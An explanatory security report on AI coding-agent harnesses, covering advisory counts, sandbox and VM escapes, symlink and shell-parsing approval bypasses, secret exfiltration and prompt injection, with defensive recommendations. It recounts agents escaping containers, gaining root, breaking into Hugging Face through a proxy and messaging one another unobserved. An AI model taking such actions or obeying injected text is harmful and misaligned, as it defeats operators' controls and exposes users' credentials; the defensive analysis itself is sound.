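Most of the advisory evidence comes from OpenClaw, which is an unusual harness. It accepts messages from 15 chat platforms, so its channel layer has far more places to go wrong than a programming tool that runs in a terminal. This partly explains the 119 channel advisories. Zhang and colleagues expect their categories to apply to similar harnesses but tested them only on OpenClaw.

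Advisory counts also depend on how much attention researchers give a project. By early March 2026, OpenClaw was the most-starred software project on GitHub, according to Li and colleagues, which made it an attractive target for people looking for flaws. Between the February sample of 190 advisories and the April total of 470, the command rules fell from the largest layer to the third largest, even though their count rose from 46 to 77, because researchers had filed even more reports about other components. A harness with few advisories may be safer, or fewer people may have examined it.

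Even the total number of advisories varies by source. Li and colleagues found just over 100 OpenClaw advisories in public trackers by April, while Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 over the same period. Some attacks produce few advisories. Investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace, but the whole plugin and skill layer has only 28 advisories. A malicious skill may only need to be removed from the marketplace, whereas one advisory can cover a flaw that affects every user.

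Prompt injection is probably the most undercounted fault. An advisory normally identifies a faulty version and a repaired one. If a model obeys a hostile web page that the harness fetched and labelled correctly, there may be no code to repair and therefore no advisory to publish. The four OpenClaw advisories on injected data exist because the harness had handled that data carelessly. One malicious skill told users to install a program that gave the attacker control of their computers, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace it to an ordinary bug report on GitHub, with no advisory. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition with a category for coding agents, similarly excluded manipulated model output unless it crossed a security boundary, as Rashidi reports. The context window's 2.3% share therefore measures how often people filed advisories about that layer, and estimating how often hostile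 text misleads an agent requires experiments.

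## Case reports of sandbox and container escape

Advisories describe flaws one at a time, but an escape often depends on a combination of programs and settings. Case reports from 2025 and 2026 describe such combinations, in which agents escaped through kernel bugs, settings that gave the sandbox access to the host, files that a program outside the sandbox later ran, and network services with wider access than the sandbox.

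### How a container isolates code

Harnesses run generated code in a sandbox because checking the code beforehand is unreliable. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes PandasAI, a library that turned questions about data into Python code and filtered dangerous operations out of the code before running it. NVIDIA's security testers got past the filter by calling functions in other libraries that the permitted libraries had loaded, which let them run commands on the machine. The library's developers later offered an extension that runs the code in a container.

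On Linux, the kernel restricts the processes in a container in several ways.

- Namespaces give the processes their own view of the system. For example, a process in a separate network namespace has its own network interfaces, and one in a separate process namespace cannot see the host's other programs.
- Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources the processes can use. They keep a runaway program from slowing down the whole machine, but they don't hide anything.
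- Capabilities, in Linux, are portions of the administrator's power. The administrator account, root, can do almost anything, so Linux divides its power into separate rights, such as configuring the network, and a container normally keeps only some of them. These are different from Hardy's capabilities, because they permit a kind of operation and do not name a particular object.
- A system-call filter limits what the processes can ask of the kernel. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. Refusing the calls that a container doesn't need also puts the kernel code behind them out of reach.
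- Mounts determine which files appear inside. A container starts with its own directory tree, and whoever starts it can attach folders from the host, either read-only or writable.

The host's kernel enforces all these restrictions and also handles the contained program's system calls. A flaw in the code that handles those calls may therefore let the program remove the restrictions.

### Stronger kinds of isolation

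Other sandboxes put a layer of software between the agent's code and the host's kernel. gVisor, a sandbox developed at Google, is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and software on the host imitates devices such as disks and network cards for it. This software imitates only a few devices for a microVM but may imitate many for a full virtual machine.

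| Isolation | What answers the code's system calls | What an attacker must still defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or the container runtime (the program that sets up containers) |
| gVisor | gVisor | gVisor, then the host's kernel through the limited set of calls that gVisor can make |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel | The guest kernel, unless the agent already has root access there, then the hypervisor or the few imitated devices |
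| Full virtual machine | A guest kernel | The same barriers as in a microVM, but with more device code in which to find a flaw |

The amount of device code appears to matter in practice. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a full virtual machine and read a file on the host. The machine used QEMU, which imitates devices, and KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

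The post reports three escapes. In the first, the agent used a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier, but the attempt froze the host before the agent could read the file. After the researcher updated the kernel, the agent got out through libslirp, a library that supplies the virtual machine's network connection. The researcher's Linux distribution, Debian 12, still shipped a version with one known flaw and another that libslirp's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. The researcher then built the latest QEMU and libslirp with only the necessary features. The agent escaped again by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

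Removing features helped. The agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not exploit it because the virtual machine ran without a display. It also failed to escape from Firecracker, a microVM program designed to have little device code, although it froze the machine through flaws in the Linux kernel. The researcher thinks the agent might have escaped with more time.

This was an informal test of one model on one computer. The researcher started the agent on the host so that a crash of the virtual machine would not end the run. That made cheating possible, and the researcher relied on being able to audit the final exploit. The test still gives good reason to prefer a microVM for a capable agent, and to install security updates quickly with any kind of isolation.

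### Settings that hand over the host

Some sandboxes can be escaped without exploiting a bug, because their settings already give access to the host. In one case from OpenClaw's container advisories, unchecked settings could expose Docker's control interface inside a container. Docker's background service normally runs as root, so a program that can send it requests can create a new container with the host's whole disk attached and bypass the first container's restrictions.

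A privileged container has a similar weakness because it keeps all the Linux capabilities, runs without the usual system-call filter and can use the host's devices. The danger of a writable mount depends on what it contains. An agent needs to write to the project folder, but if the mount covers the whole disk, the agent can also change the user's startup files and read saved passwords.

These settings are especially dangerous on systems that manage many containers. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, called a cluster, and starts them in units called pods. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents created a privileged pod in a cluster connected to Hugging Face's systems, with access to the host's files, processes and network. A week later, agents created a privileged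 pod with a host mount in OpenAI's own cluster.

The agents had gained extensive rights in both places before they used permissive pod settings to extend their control from the cluster manager to the machines underneath. A cluster policy can block pods with these settings, but an agent with full administrator rights could probably remove the policy. Code in a sandbox therefore should not hold credentials for the system that creates sandboxes.

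To prevent this kind of escape, a harness should keep control interfaces outside the sandbox, refuse privileged mode and mount only the folders the task needs. Running the container inside a virtual machine adds some protection against mistakes, because a privileged container can then take over only the virtual machine. How much this helps depends on what the virtual machine can reach.

### Bugs in the kernel or container runtime

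According to OpenAI, on 19 July 2026 agents in a sandbox found that the host machine's kernel had a recently published flaw. They adapted an existing exploit, escaped a container and gained root access on the host. A bug in the container runtime can have the same effect, because the runtime uses the host's privileges while setting up a container.

Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws, but systems remain exposed between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. If each workload runs in its own microVM, an attacker who exploits only a guest-kernel bug should gain control of only that microVM. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code.

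A virtual machine loses much of this benefit if the host shares too many files with it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had this problem on Macs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent loop runs directly on the user's computer, where the harness's permission rules limit its file access. Shell commands and code that Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine behind the operating system's hypervisor.

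In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, their name for a way out of that virtual machine. The security news site The Hacker News reported that Cowork had mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the virtual machine with write access. Only the virtual machine's root user could see the mount. The agent's commands ran as an ordinary user behind a system-call filter, so the Mac's files were safe only as long as the guest kernel kept that user from becoming root.

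The guest kernel had a flaw in code for editing network packets, which normally only an administrator can reach. But the virtual machine let ordinary users create user namespaces, which gave them enough administrator rights over a private network to reach the faulty code. Once the agent had root access in the virtual machine, it could use the mount to read and write files with the rights of the Mac's logged-in user, without a permission request appearing. These files included cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other computers.

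Because of Cowork's mount, the attack only had to gain root inside the virtual machine and did not have to defeat the hypervisor. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that fixing this one bug would leave the design exposed to the next, because similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of the kernel. The criticism of the mount is sound, since any other bug that gave the agent root access would have exposed the same files.

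Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the folders the user had connected, or at least making the mount read-only. Sharing fewer folders is the better fix, because an agent with a read-only view of the whole disk could still read the user's credentials. The company also suggested preventing ordinary users from creating user namespaces, stopping the kernel from loading extra modules automatically and tightening the system-call filter.

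Press reports are inconsistent about whether Anthropic patched SharedRoot. The Hacker News cites Accomplish AI's estimate that about 500,000 people who ran local sessions on Macs were affected before a patch, but also says Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" without issuing a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* also describes the issue as addressed but reports no direct fix.

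"Patched" most likely refers loosely to a change in Cowork's default. The latest version ran sessions in the cloud unless the user chose otherwise, and a cloud session avoids the mount on the Mac. The kernel bug had a separate fix, which TechRadar dates to mid-June 2026, but a virtual machine with an older kernel would still have been vulnerable. None of these reports mentions a change to the mount itself. When they were published, Anthropic had not patched the design, and people who still ran local sessions remained exposed.

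The figure of 500,000 is the number of people who may have been exposed. Accomplish AI demonstrated the attack on its own Mac, and SOCRadar, a security company, found no confirmed use by attackers. SOCRadar also reports that the attack required, among other conditions, a local session, a vulnerable guest kernel and a writable mount of the host's files.

### Files that a program outside the sandbox later runs

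A coding agent has to write files in the project folder, and programs outside the sandbox read that folder. An editor's settings may name a program for the editor to start, and a hook's configuration contains commands for the harness to run. The sandbox doesn't distinguish a change to one of these files from any other permitted write, but an unconfined program may later act on the change with all the user's permissions.

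Ari Marzouk, a security researcher, spent six months looking for security flaws in integrated development environments (IDEs), code editors with tools for building and testing software. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Marzouk had disclosed more than 30 flaws under the name IDEsaster. Of these, 24 had received identifiers in CVE, the public register of software flaws. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Zed.

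In an IDEsaster attack, hostile text misleads the model, the agent makes a tool call that runs without the user's approval, and an ordinary editor feature completes the attack. In some cases, the agent changed the editor's settings so that the editor ran a program supplied by the attacker. In others, the agent put private data in a file that also referred to a description on the attacker's server, and the editor sent the data to that server when it fetched the description.

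The attacks that ran a program depended on automatic approval of file writes, which was the default for files in the project folder. That default seems reasonable if a file write can only change a file. Marzouk attributes the flaws to developers who treated the editor's features as safe because they had been there for years, and who overlooked what an agent could do with them. Every AI-equipped IDE in Marzouk's tests was vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

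Pillar Security, the vendor for which Sarig writes, found the same weakness in four products that do have sandboxes. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, these were Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In each case the agent followed the sandbox's rules and wrote a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. These programs include an editor extension that looks for the project's copy of Python and one that scans the repository's version history. Cymulate's *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* also reports that the same kind of escape recurs in several command-line agents and leaves the operating system and container runtime intact. Both companies sell security products, but Marzouk's separate work makes the pattern credible.

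Whether these are escapes is debatable. The Next Web reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google downgraded the two reports about its products. The sandbox enforced its rules on the agent's own processes, but a command chosen by the agent still ran outside it. If the sandbox is meant to prevent that, it failed. The permission layer also failed, because it approved a file write without checking which program would read the file.

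NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that the agent be unable to change its own configuration files, wherever they are, even if the user approves. Only the user should edit them, by hand. It is hard to decide which files count as configuration because each new editor extension may read a new kind of file, and a list of protected files leaves any file missing from it unprotected.

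Running the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox gives broader protection, because a file the agent plants then affects only programs under the same restrictions. But this doesn't cover a user who runs the project's tests in another terminal outside the sandbox. The agent may have written those tests, and no list of configuration files would include them. The project's own programs also need to run inside the sandbox until somebody has reviewed the changes.

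### An allowed service with wider access than the sandbox

The break-in at Hugging Face began in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, where OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

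The agents' containers could reach a package proxy, an internal server that downloads software packages on behalf of other machines. OpenAI had allowed this access so that agents could install what they needed without contacting the public internet. The proxy ran JFrog's Artifactory and, unlike the containers, could connect to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to send their own requests to the internet.

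On 9 July, an agent gained root access on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then went through the proxy, a route that stronger isolation of the container would not have closed.

Over the next few days, agents looking for answers to their test tasks ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. OpenAI does not report that any outsider planted instructions. Anthropic has also seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox. A sandbox designed only around prompt injection therefore doesn't account for an agent that tries to escape to finish its own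 task.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the weakness. In May, agents began using the proxy to leave each other messages, which they could do without exploiting a flaw because they all had the same login. By 26 May they had used the proxy to reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The proxy went down on 4 July under heavy use by agents. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

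Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. After the July repair, the containers could still reach the proxy and the proxy could still reach the internet, so a single new flaw was enough for an escape.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that an allowlist gives the agent "the reach of any destination it can take over". People who draw up an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each entry, but they also need to ask what each service can connect to and what would happen if the agent controlled it.

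GitLab suggests limiting the proxy's connections to the package registries it serves and blocking functions that ordinary downloads never use, such as administrative ones. It also recommends watching for unusual traffic and treating any service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. Restricting the proxy's connections would have limited this escape the most, because an agent that controlled the proxy could have reached only a few sites. It probably would not have stopped the agents from leaving each other messages.

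GitLab's account, written two weeks before OpenAI published its report, describes an escape that took about an hour. That description is misleading because, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had been exploring the proxy since the spring, and OpenAI had trained the research model partly while agents could use the proxy to reach the internet. A model new to the environment might have needed longer.

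OpenAI responded by removing the proxy from the research environment. It also required a microVM for every workload there, which addresses escapes through the kernel like the one on 19 July. To address the route to Hugging Face, it is also putting two layers of network control around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

Most of the detail about this incident comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's report. The agents' behaviour may also be unusual, because OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that attacks on systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their earlier rate when the model ran with Codex's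 normal harness and system prompt.

An allowed service can also leak data without being taken over. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a finding by the security company Prompt Armor. Cowork's egress allowlist included Anthropic's service for developers, which accepts file uploads. Hostile text could lead the agent to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. The service and the allowlist both worked as designed, so the fault was an overly broad permission, like Lampson's legitimate channels. An allowlist of server names cannot prevent such uploads, because the user's account and the attacker's are on the same server. The harness would also have to check which account each request uses.

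### NVIDIA's controls and the gaps they leave

NVIDIA's security testers consider three sandbox controls mandatory and recommend six more. The table matches these nine controls to the escape routes and lists the main gap in each.

| Control | Status | Way out it helps to close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Allowed service | An agent can misuse or take over a permitted service |
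| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | Host settings; files run later | Dangerous files inside the folder |
| Block changes to the agent's configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Files run later | Tests and build scripts |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Host settings | Secrets inside the folder |
| Put the whole editor, and everything it starts, in the sandbox | Recommended | Files run later | Programs that the user starts elsewhere |
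| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Kernel bugs | Host folders shared too widely |
| Ask again for every exception to the isolation rules | Recommended | Allowed service; host settings | Users who approve out of habit |
| Keep secrets away from the agent and supply them only where needed | Recommended | Limits the damage from all four | Misuse of access while the task needs it |
| Clear out old code and secrets from the sandbox | Recommended | Limits the damage from all four | Whatever the current task needs |

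NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the harness cannot monitor or control a program once a tool call has started it.

The guidance is also designed to keep approval requests rare, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. An organisation first sets prohibitions that no user can override. The agent may then read and write freely in the project folder, except for configuration files, and may perform a few specifically permitted operations elsewhere. Anything else needs approval each time.

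NVIDIA designed the mandatory controls mainly against indirect prompt injection, and they suit that purpose, but they do less against an agent that can exploit a kernel. After the escapes at OpenAI and Trail of Bits, a separate kernel ought to be mandatory for any agent with strong hacking skills, and probably for any agent that runs code from strangers. The list also doesn't directly forbid privileged containers or exposed control interfaces. Anyone who follows it should add that rule, because either setting can undo several of the other controls.

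These cases can't show which escape route is most common. Researchers publish the escapes that work and seldom mention failed attempts, and a company may never detect an escape that does no visible damage. Trail of Bits' failed attempt on Firecracker is an exception, but it was a single run with limited time. Estimating how often an agent escapes from a particular sandbox requires many attempts under fixed conditions, with the failures counted.

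## Case reports of approvals and path checks that failed

An agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox when the harness or the user checks a description of an action, such as a file name or the text of a command, and a different action then runs. Checks that do not cover what runs are the largest class of fault in OpenClaw's advisories.

### File names that lead elsewhere

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file or folder. A program that writes to the link normally changes whatever it points to. Repositories can contain links, so a stranger can put one in a project under any name.

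Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes an attack that worked on six coding tools. A hostile repository contains a link disguised as a settings file. The link points to a file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can be used to log in to the user's computer. The README has instructions to add a line containing the attacker's key to the settings file. If the user tells the agent to set up the project, the agent adds the key to the login list. The attacker can then log in without a password if the computer accepts remote connections.

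| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Released a fix in May |
| Claude Code | A request that named the link | Rejected the report; current versions warn about links |
| Augment | Nothing, for reads or writes | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced |
| Cursor | A proposed change under the link's name | Released a fix in version 3.0 |
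| Google Antigravity | A request that named the link | Released a fix in May |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged the report; no fix announced |

In Amazon Q and Windsurf, the user could only reverse a change after it was made, and by then the attacker might have used the new key. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the target as a sensitive configuration file, but the approval request mentioned only an edit to "project_settings.json". The harness probably built the request from the file name in the tool call, so the user never learned that the file was sensitive.

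Anthropic replied that the attack fell outside its threat model, the attacks it undertakes to defend against, because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Wiz answers that consent requires accurate information. Anthropic's position is coherent for harm that stays within the trusted folder, but it is weaker here because Claude Code's Manual mode asks before the file tools leave the project folder. A user who saw a request about a project file therefore had reason to think the edit would stay inside that folder.

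The two companies also disagree about dates. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the fault. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and confirms the warning only in version 2.1.173 and later. Both accounts could be true if the early warning missed some cases.

Google owns Wiz and is one of the vendors Wiz credits with fixing the fault promptly, but Amazon and Cursor also treated the fault as a vulnerability. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that attackers have used it.

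An older fault in Claude Code could be exploited without a link. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), Claude Code decided whether a file was inside the working folder by checking whether the text of the file's path began with the folder's path. If the project is in a folder called "parser", files in a neighbouring folder called "parser-private" pass this check because their paths begin with the same letters. The attacker needed such a folder to exist, or a way to create one, and a way to get text into the agent's context. Anthropic fixed the fault. A correct check compares canonical paths, which are the full locations after the system has followed every link and expanded every abbreviation.

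### Commands that the shell reads differently

A shell rewrites a command before running it. It replaces variables with their values, expands the user's aliases, removes quotation marks and splits the line at symbols that join commands. Each program then interprets its own options. A check that reads the original text has to predict all these steps correctly.

Sarig gives several examples of commands that a text check can misjudge. A harmless-looking program for finding files has an option that deletes everything it finds. A familiar command name may be an alias the user has set up for something else, or a line may pass a whole script to a second shell. Claude Code had a fault of this kind in February 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), Claude Code did not properly validate commands that fed one program's output into a text-editing program, so an attacker could bypass its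 restrictions on writing files.

A list of forbidden strings leaves gaps because it blocks particular ways of writing a command, while the user wants to prevent an effect. There is no practical limit to the ways of deleting a file from a shell, and each newly installed program can add more, so blocking one reported bypass leaves the others open.

Lists of permitted commands are safer, but they fail if an entry is too general. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows almost anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that auto mode ignores rules known to allow arbitrary code, but that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Auto mode's classifier is therefore told to judge a command by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess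 the script.

A classifier can misjudge a command's effect, however. Under Joshi's rule, the harness runs a command without asking only if it can parse the command exactly, so an unfamiliar construction triggers an approval request. This is more predictable than using a classifier, but produces more requests.

### Restrictions that did not reach the command

Software projects use continuous integration (CI), which runs automated jobs to test or review each proposed change (called a pull request on GitHub). Microsoft (2026) explains that GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running these jobs, was designed for fixed tasks such as running tests. An agent added to such a job may also treat ordinary language as instructions. On a public repository, strangers can write the issues and pull requests that the agent reads, and the machine running the job often holds passwords and service keys.

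Gemini CLI, Google's command-line harness, has a headless mode that lets it run in these jobs without a person present. Google's advisory about it, listed in OSV as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two faults.

- In headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded its settings and environment variables (named values that programs read when they start). A hostile pull request could supply variables that caused the attacker's code to run.
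- In the mode that approves every tool call automatically, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on its tools. An operator could permit a single harmless shell command, and the harness would run any command. Google had recommended a strict list of this kind for jobs that sort issues from the public.

In the second case, the harness accepted the operator's sensible rule but never applied it when running commands in automatic mode. Hostile text in an issue could therefore trigger any shell command, even though the settings file appeared to prevent this.

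The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker needed no account on the system and no action from a user. Only headless jobs were exposed.

In version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI applies the list in automatic mode and requires explicit trust before it loads a folder's settings in headless mode. Google warned that the fix would break some existing jobs and that some might fail without an error message. Operators whose jobs read text from strangers should follow Google's hardening guidance before declaring the folder trusted. The protection of those jobs still depends on how well the operator follows that guidance.

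Microsoft found that Claude Code's version for GitHub Actions removed secrets from the environment variables of programs started through the shell, but did not apply the same protection to its file-reading tool. Linux makes a process's environment variables available as a file, so the tool could open that file and read the key for Anthropic's service, and possibly other credentials. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes a related weakness in Gemini CLI. It removed secrets from a new process's environment, but that process could still read them from the process that had started it.

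### Safe steps that together publish a secret

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in their default configurations on the vendors' own repositories. Meged published the findings in July 2026 and demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the basic pattern. A pull request includes a bug report that contains commands. The harness approves a command because it only reads data, then posts the output in the public discussion because the job normally reports its work there. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they publish any secret in the output. The harness approves the command as read-only without checking where its output will go.

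Meged found three faults in succession in Claude Code's GitHub action.

1. The harness ran 23 checks for hostile commands. One of them treated the value of an option for git, the version-control program, as harmless text, but git treated that value as the location of a program to run. This let an attacker run arbitrary code.

2. Anthropic removed the agent's access to the shell. Meged then extracted secrets through read commands that the harness approved automatically.

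3. After further repairs, Meged sent secrets out through public download counters on Hugging Face. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Claude Code had pre-approved the entire Hugging Face site for its web-fetching tool. Requests there skipped both the approval request and the operator's list of allowed tools. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, and each fetch of an attacker's file counts as a download, so a pattern of fetches can encode a secret.

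The download counter can leak information, as the bill can in Lampson's list of leaks. Anthropic approved the site by name, although different people control different parts of it. INCIBE rates this fault as medium severity.

Each patch closed the reported route, and Meged used the patch to work out where to look next. Meged told Help Net Security that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy" and that the company paid a reward in every round. But Meged objects that paying for each bug separately encourages a vendor to treat the problem as solved while the underlying design stays the same. Google presented its fix as a change to Gemini CLI's trust model, which Meged thinks describes the problem better.

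In Codex, two stages of a job shared one folder, so an attacker could use the first stage to write instructions that the second, more privileged stage loaded as trusted. OpenAI split the job into isolated parts. According to Witts, the vendors have patched all of Meged's findings. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* warns that other organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk.

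Novee works on automated security testing and benefits from attention to such flaws. However, Google's advisory credits Meged, and the public record of the Hugging Face fault describes the same channel. There is good evidence that the faults existed, but three products are too few to show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

A gap between check and use can also occur when the check is a person's approval. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a job that a project maintainer authorises by adding a label to a discussion. The harness should keep text written after that moment from reaching the agent, but it could take the cutoff time from an action by a different user with fewer rights, which let in text the maintainer had never approved. Anthropic rated the fault's severity as high, at 7.5 out of 10.

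### Repairs that tie the check to the action

When editing a file, the harness should follow any links once and keep the resulting file open. It can open the file without changing it, get its real location from the operating system, decide whether to allow the edit, and write through the same file descriptor. If it follows the link only to prepare the approval request and later reopens the file by name, another process could redirect the link while the user is reading the request. A new file doesn't exist yet, so the harness has to hold the destination folder open instead.

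A sandbox checks shell commands more reliably because the operating system applies its limits after the shell has rewritten the text. Those limits must also cover the harness's own file tools, or they leave the kind of gap that Microsoft found. Joshi also requires the sandbox to block renames and changes to parent folders. Otherwise a command could rename a protected folder and reach its files under a path that no rule covers.

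An approval request should show the real target. Wiz recommends that the harness clearly warn the user if the target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user has answered. Joshi would put the harness's own reason for asking at the top of the request. This helps because the model's explanation may reflect text that a stranger wrote.

A harness should decide whether to publish output separately from whether to run the command that produced it, because a comment, public log or web request can leak data even if the command changed nothing. Meged recommends rechecking trust whenever a later step uses an earlier result. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload or pull request is public, private or trusted before the action runs. A simpler protection is to keep secrets out of any job that reads text from strangers, which limits what the job can leak.

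### Why frequent requests weaken review

An accurate permission request helps only if the user reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

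The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each saw only one dangerous request, so the decline is measured across different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the request at random, and it published the results to support making automatic review the default. Still, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence against relying on approval requests as the main barrier.

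Frequent approval requests also lead users to remove the check. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

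A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests because actions inside its limits don't need approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in 14, would still have interrupted the user under manual approval.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably concern quality rather than safety, but they show that users don't approve everything. This supports NVIDIA's advice to keep approval requests rare. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

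## Case reports of untrusted text taken as instructions

Several of the attacks on permission checks began with text that a stranger had put in a README or a pull request. The model treated the text as a request from someone entitled to make one and proposed a harmful action, which the harness then approved.

### How models learn whose instructions to follow

Role labels such as system, user and tool are tokens in the same stream as the message text, so developers have to train models to give some roles priority over others. Wallace and colleagues introduced this ranking in 2024 as the "instruction hierarchy". According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), their training teaches a model to follow lower-priority requests that are compatible with higher-priority ones and ignore those that conflict. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the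 page tells the agent to email a file, the agent should write the summary without emailing the file.

OpenAI ranks instructions by source in what it calls the chain of command, part of the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The first edition ranked the platform's rules highest, followed by instructions from the developer, the user and tools, as *On OpenAI's Model Spec* describes. By default, models were to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. In a later edition, OpenAI (2025) again barred developers and users from overriding platform rules.

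Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names three kinds of principal, meaning a party whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Anthropic calls this the principal hierarchy. It uses the document in training but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, so Claude's tendency to follow the hierarchy is learned rather than enforced.

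In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They ran the probe on a conversation that included passages of a model's reasoning. With the correct labels, the probe assigned an average probability of 85% that those passages were reasoning. The average was still 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text.

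This confusion also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. That correlation doesn't prove that style causes the failures, but in another experiment, the success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers rewrote text that imitated a trusted role, keeping its argument but removing the imitation. The conversation test used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, although the paper reports the same pattern in other models.

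### Wrong judgements and wrong labels

Instruction-authority confusion can come from the model or from the harness. If the model obeys instructions in a README that the harness correctly labelled as tool output, the fault is in the model. But if the harness puts untrusted text in a user message, even a model that gave every label the right authority would obey it, so the fault is in the harness. OpenClaw had this fault when it stored messages from other agent sessions with the user role.

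An incident report should record whether the harness labeled the untrusted text wrongly or the model followed the text despite a correct label. A developer can correct a wrong label in code and test the correction, but further training of the model may not prevent the failure when the wording changes.

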